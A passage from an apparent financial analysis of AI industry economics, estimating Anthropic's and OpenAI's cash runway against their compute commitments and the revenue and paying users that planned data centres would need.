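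Anthropic's cash makes a sudden collapse unlikely even in the second case. If its revenue stayed at the third-quarter pace of $68 billion a year and its other costs stayed at $23 billion, it would have $45 billion a year for compute. It would fall about $25 billion short in the first year and $71 billion short in each later year. With $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the $81 billion from its share sale, it could cover those shortfalls until about the middle of 2030. It would then have no money left and about $448 billion of commitments still due after 2030. Investors would probably refuse to wait that long, and suppliers might agree to renegotiate.

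OpenAI is further from the revenue it projects. It has projected $673 billion over the roughly four years to the end of 2030, according to figures from The Information that Zitron cites. That averages $168 billion a year, more than four times its third-quarter pace of $40 billion. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had told colleagues in the spring of her concern that slow sales growth could leave OpenAI unable to afford later computing deals.

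### The revenue the industry needs

Zitron has also estimated what the new data centres would have to earn. About 15.2 gigawatts of capacity was under construction in April 2026, which he converts to 11.2 gigawatts of computing equipment after allowing for cooling and other overheads. At $14 million a year per megawatt, the owners would collect $156.8 billion a year in rent. The same calculation for all 114 gigawatts that companies had announced for completion by the end of 2028 gives $1.18 trillion a year.

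The $14 million is the rent Zitron expects owners to charge, and he doubts that such rents cover their costs. His example is a 100-megawatt data centre with yearly revenue of $1.06 billion and a margin of minus 40% once its owner starts to repay the loan on the chips. But he counts the chips twice, as both depreciation and loan repayments. If he counted only depreciation and interest for the chips, the data centre would make a profit of about $123 million a year, a margin of 12%. That profit depends on a reliable tenant all year round, so Zitron is right that the owner has little room for error.

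Rent is only part of what customers have to pay for. If compute took 58% of AI developers' revenue across the industry, as it did at Anthropic, $156.8 billion of rent would require sales of about $270 billion a year. Anthropic and OpenAI together had sales of about $108 billion a year at their third-quarter pace. The $270 billion would have to be in addition to the revenue that pays for existing data centres, though it overlaps with the revenue Anthropic needs for its own commitments. At the same 58% share, the full $1.18 trillion would require sales of about $2 trillion.

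Companies can earn some of this money without selling tokens. Meta uses its chips to improve its advertising, and Google can earn its money back through search. Companies also won't build everything they announce, since only 13% of the 114 gigawatts was under construction in April.

The next table converts these sums into numbers of paying users. The first column of users assumes each person pays $2,400 a year, the average cost of Claude Code at $200 a month. The second assumes $7,560, Zitron's figure for someone who spends $30 every working day.

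| | Revenue needed per year | People at $2,400 each | People at $7,560 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's commitments before 2031 | $182 billion | 76 million | 24 million |
| Data centres under construction | $270 billion | 113 million | 36 million |
| All announced data centres | $2 trillion | 850 million | 270 million |

Programmers alone cannot supply all the users required in the first column, because there are probably fewer than 76 million professional programmers in the world. For Anthropic to cover its commitments, either programmers have to spend several times today's average, or accountants, lawyers, analysts and other office workers have to start spending as much as programmers do now. If each user paid $7,560, the data centres under construction would need 36 million users, which is plausible if AI saves each of them a few hours a week. The announced total would need 270 million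 users at that price, but most of the world's office workers earn too little for their employers to pay it.
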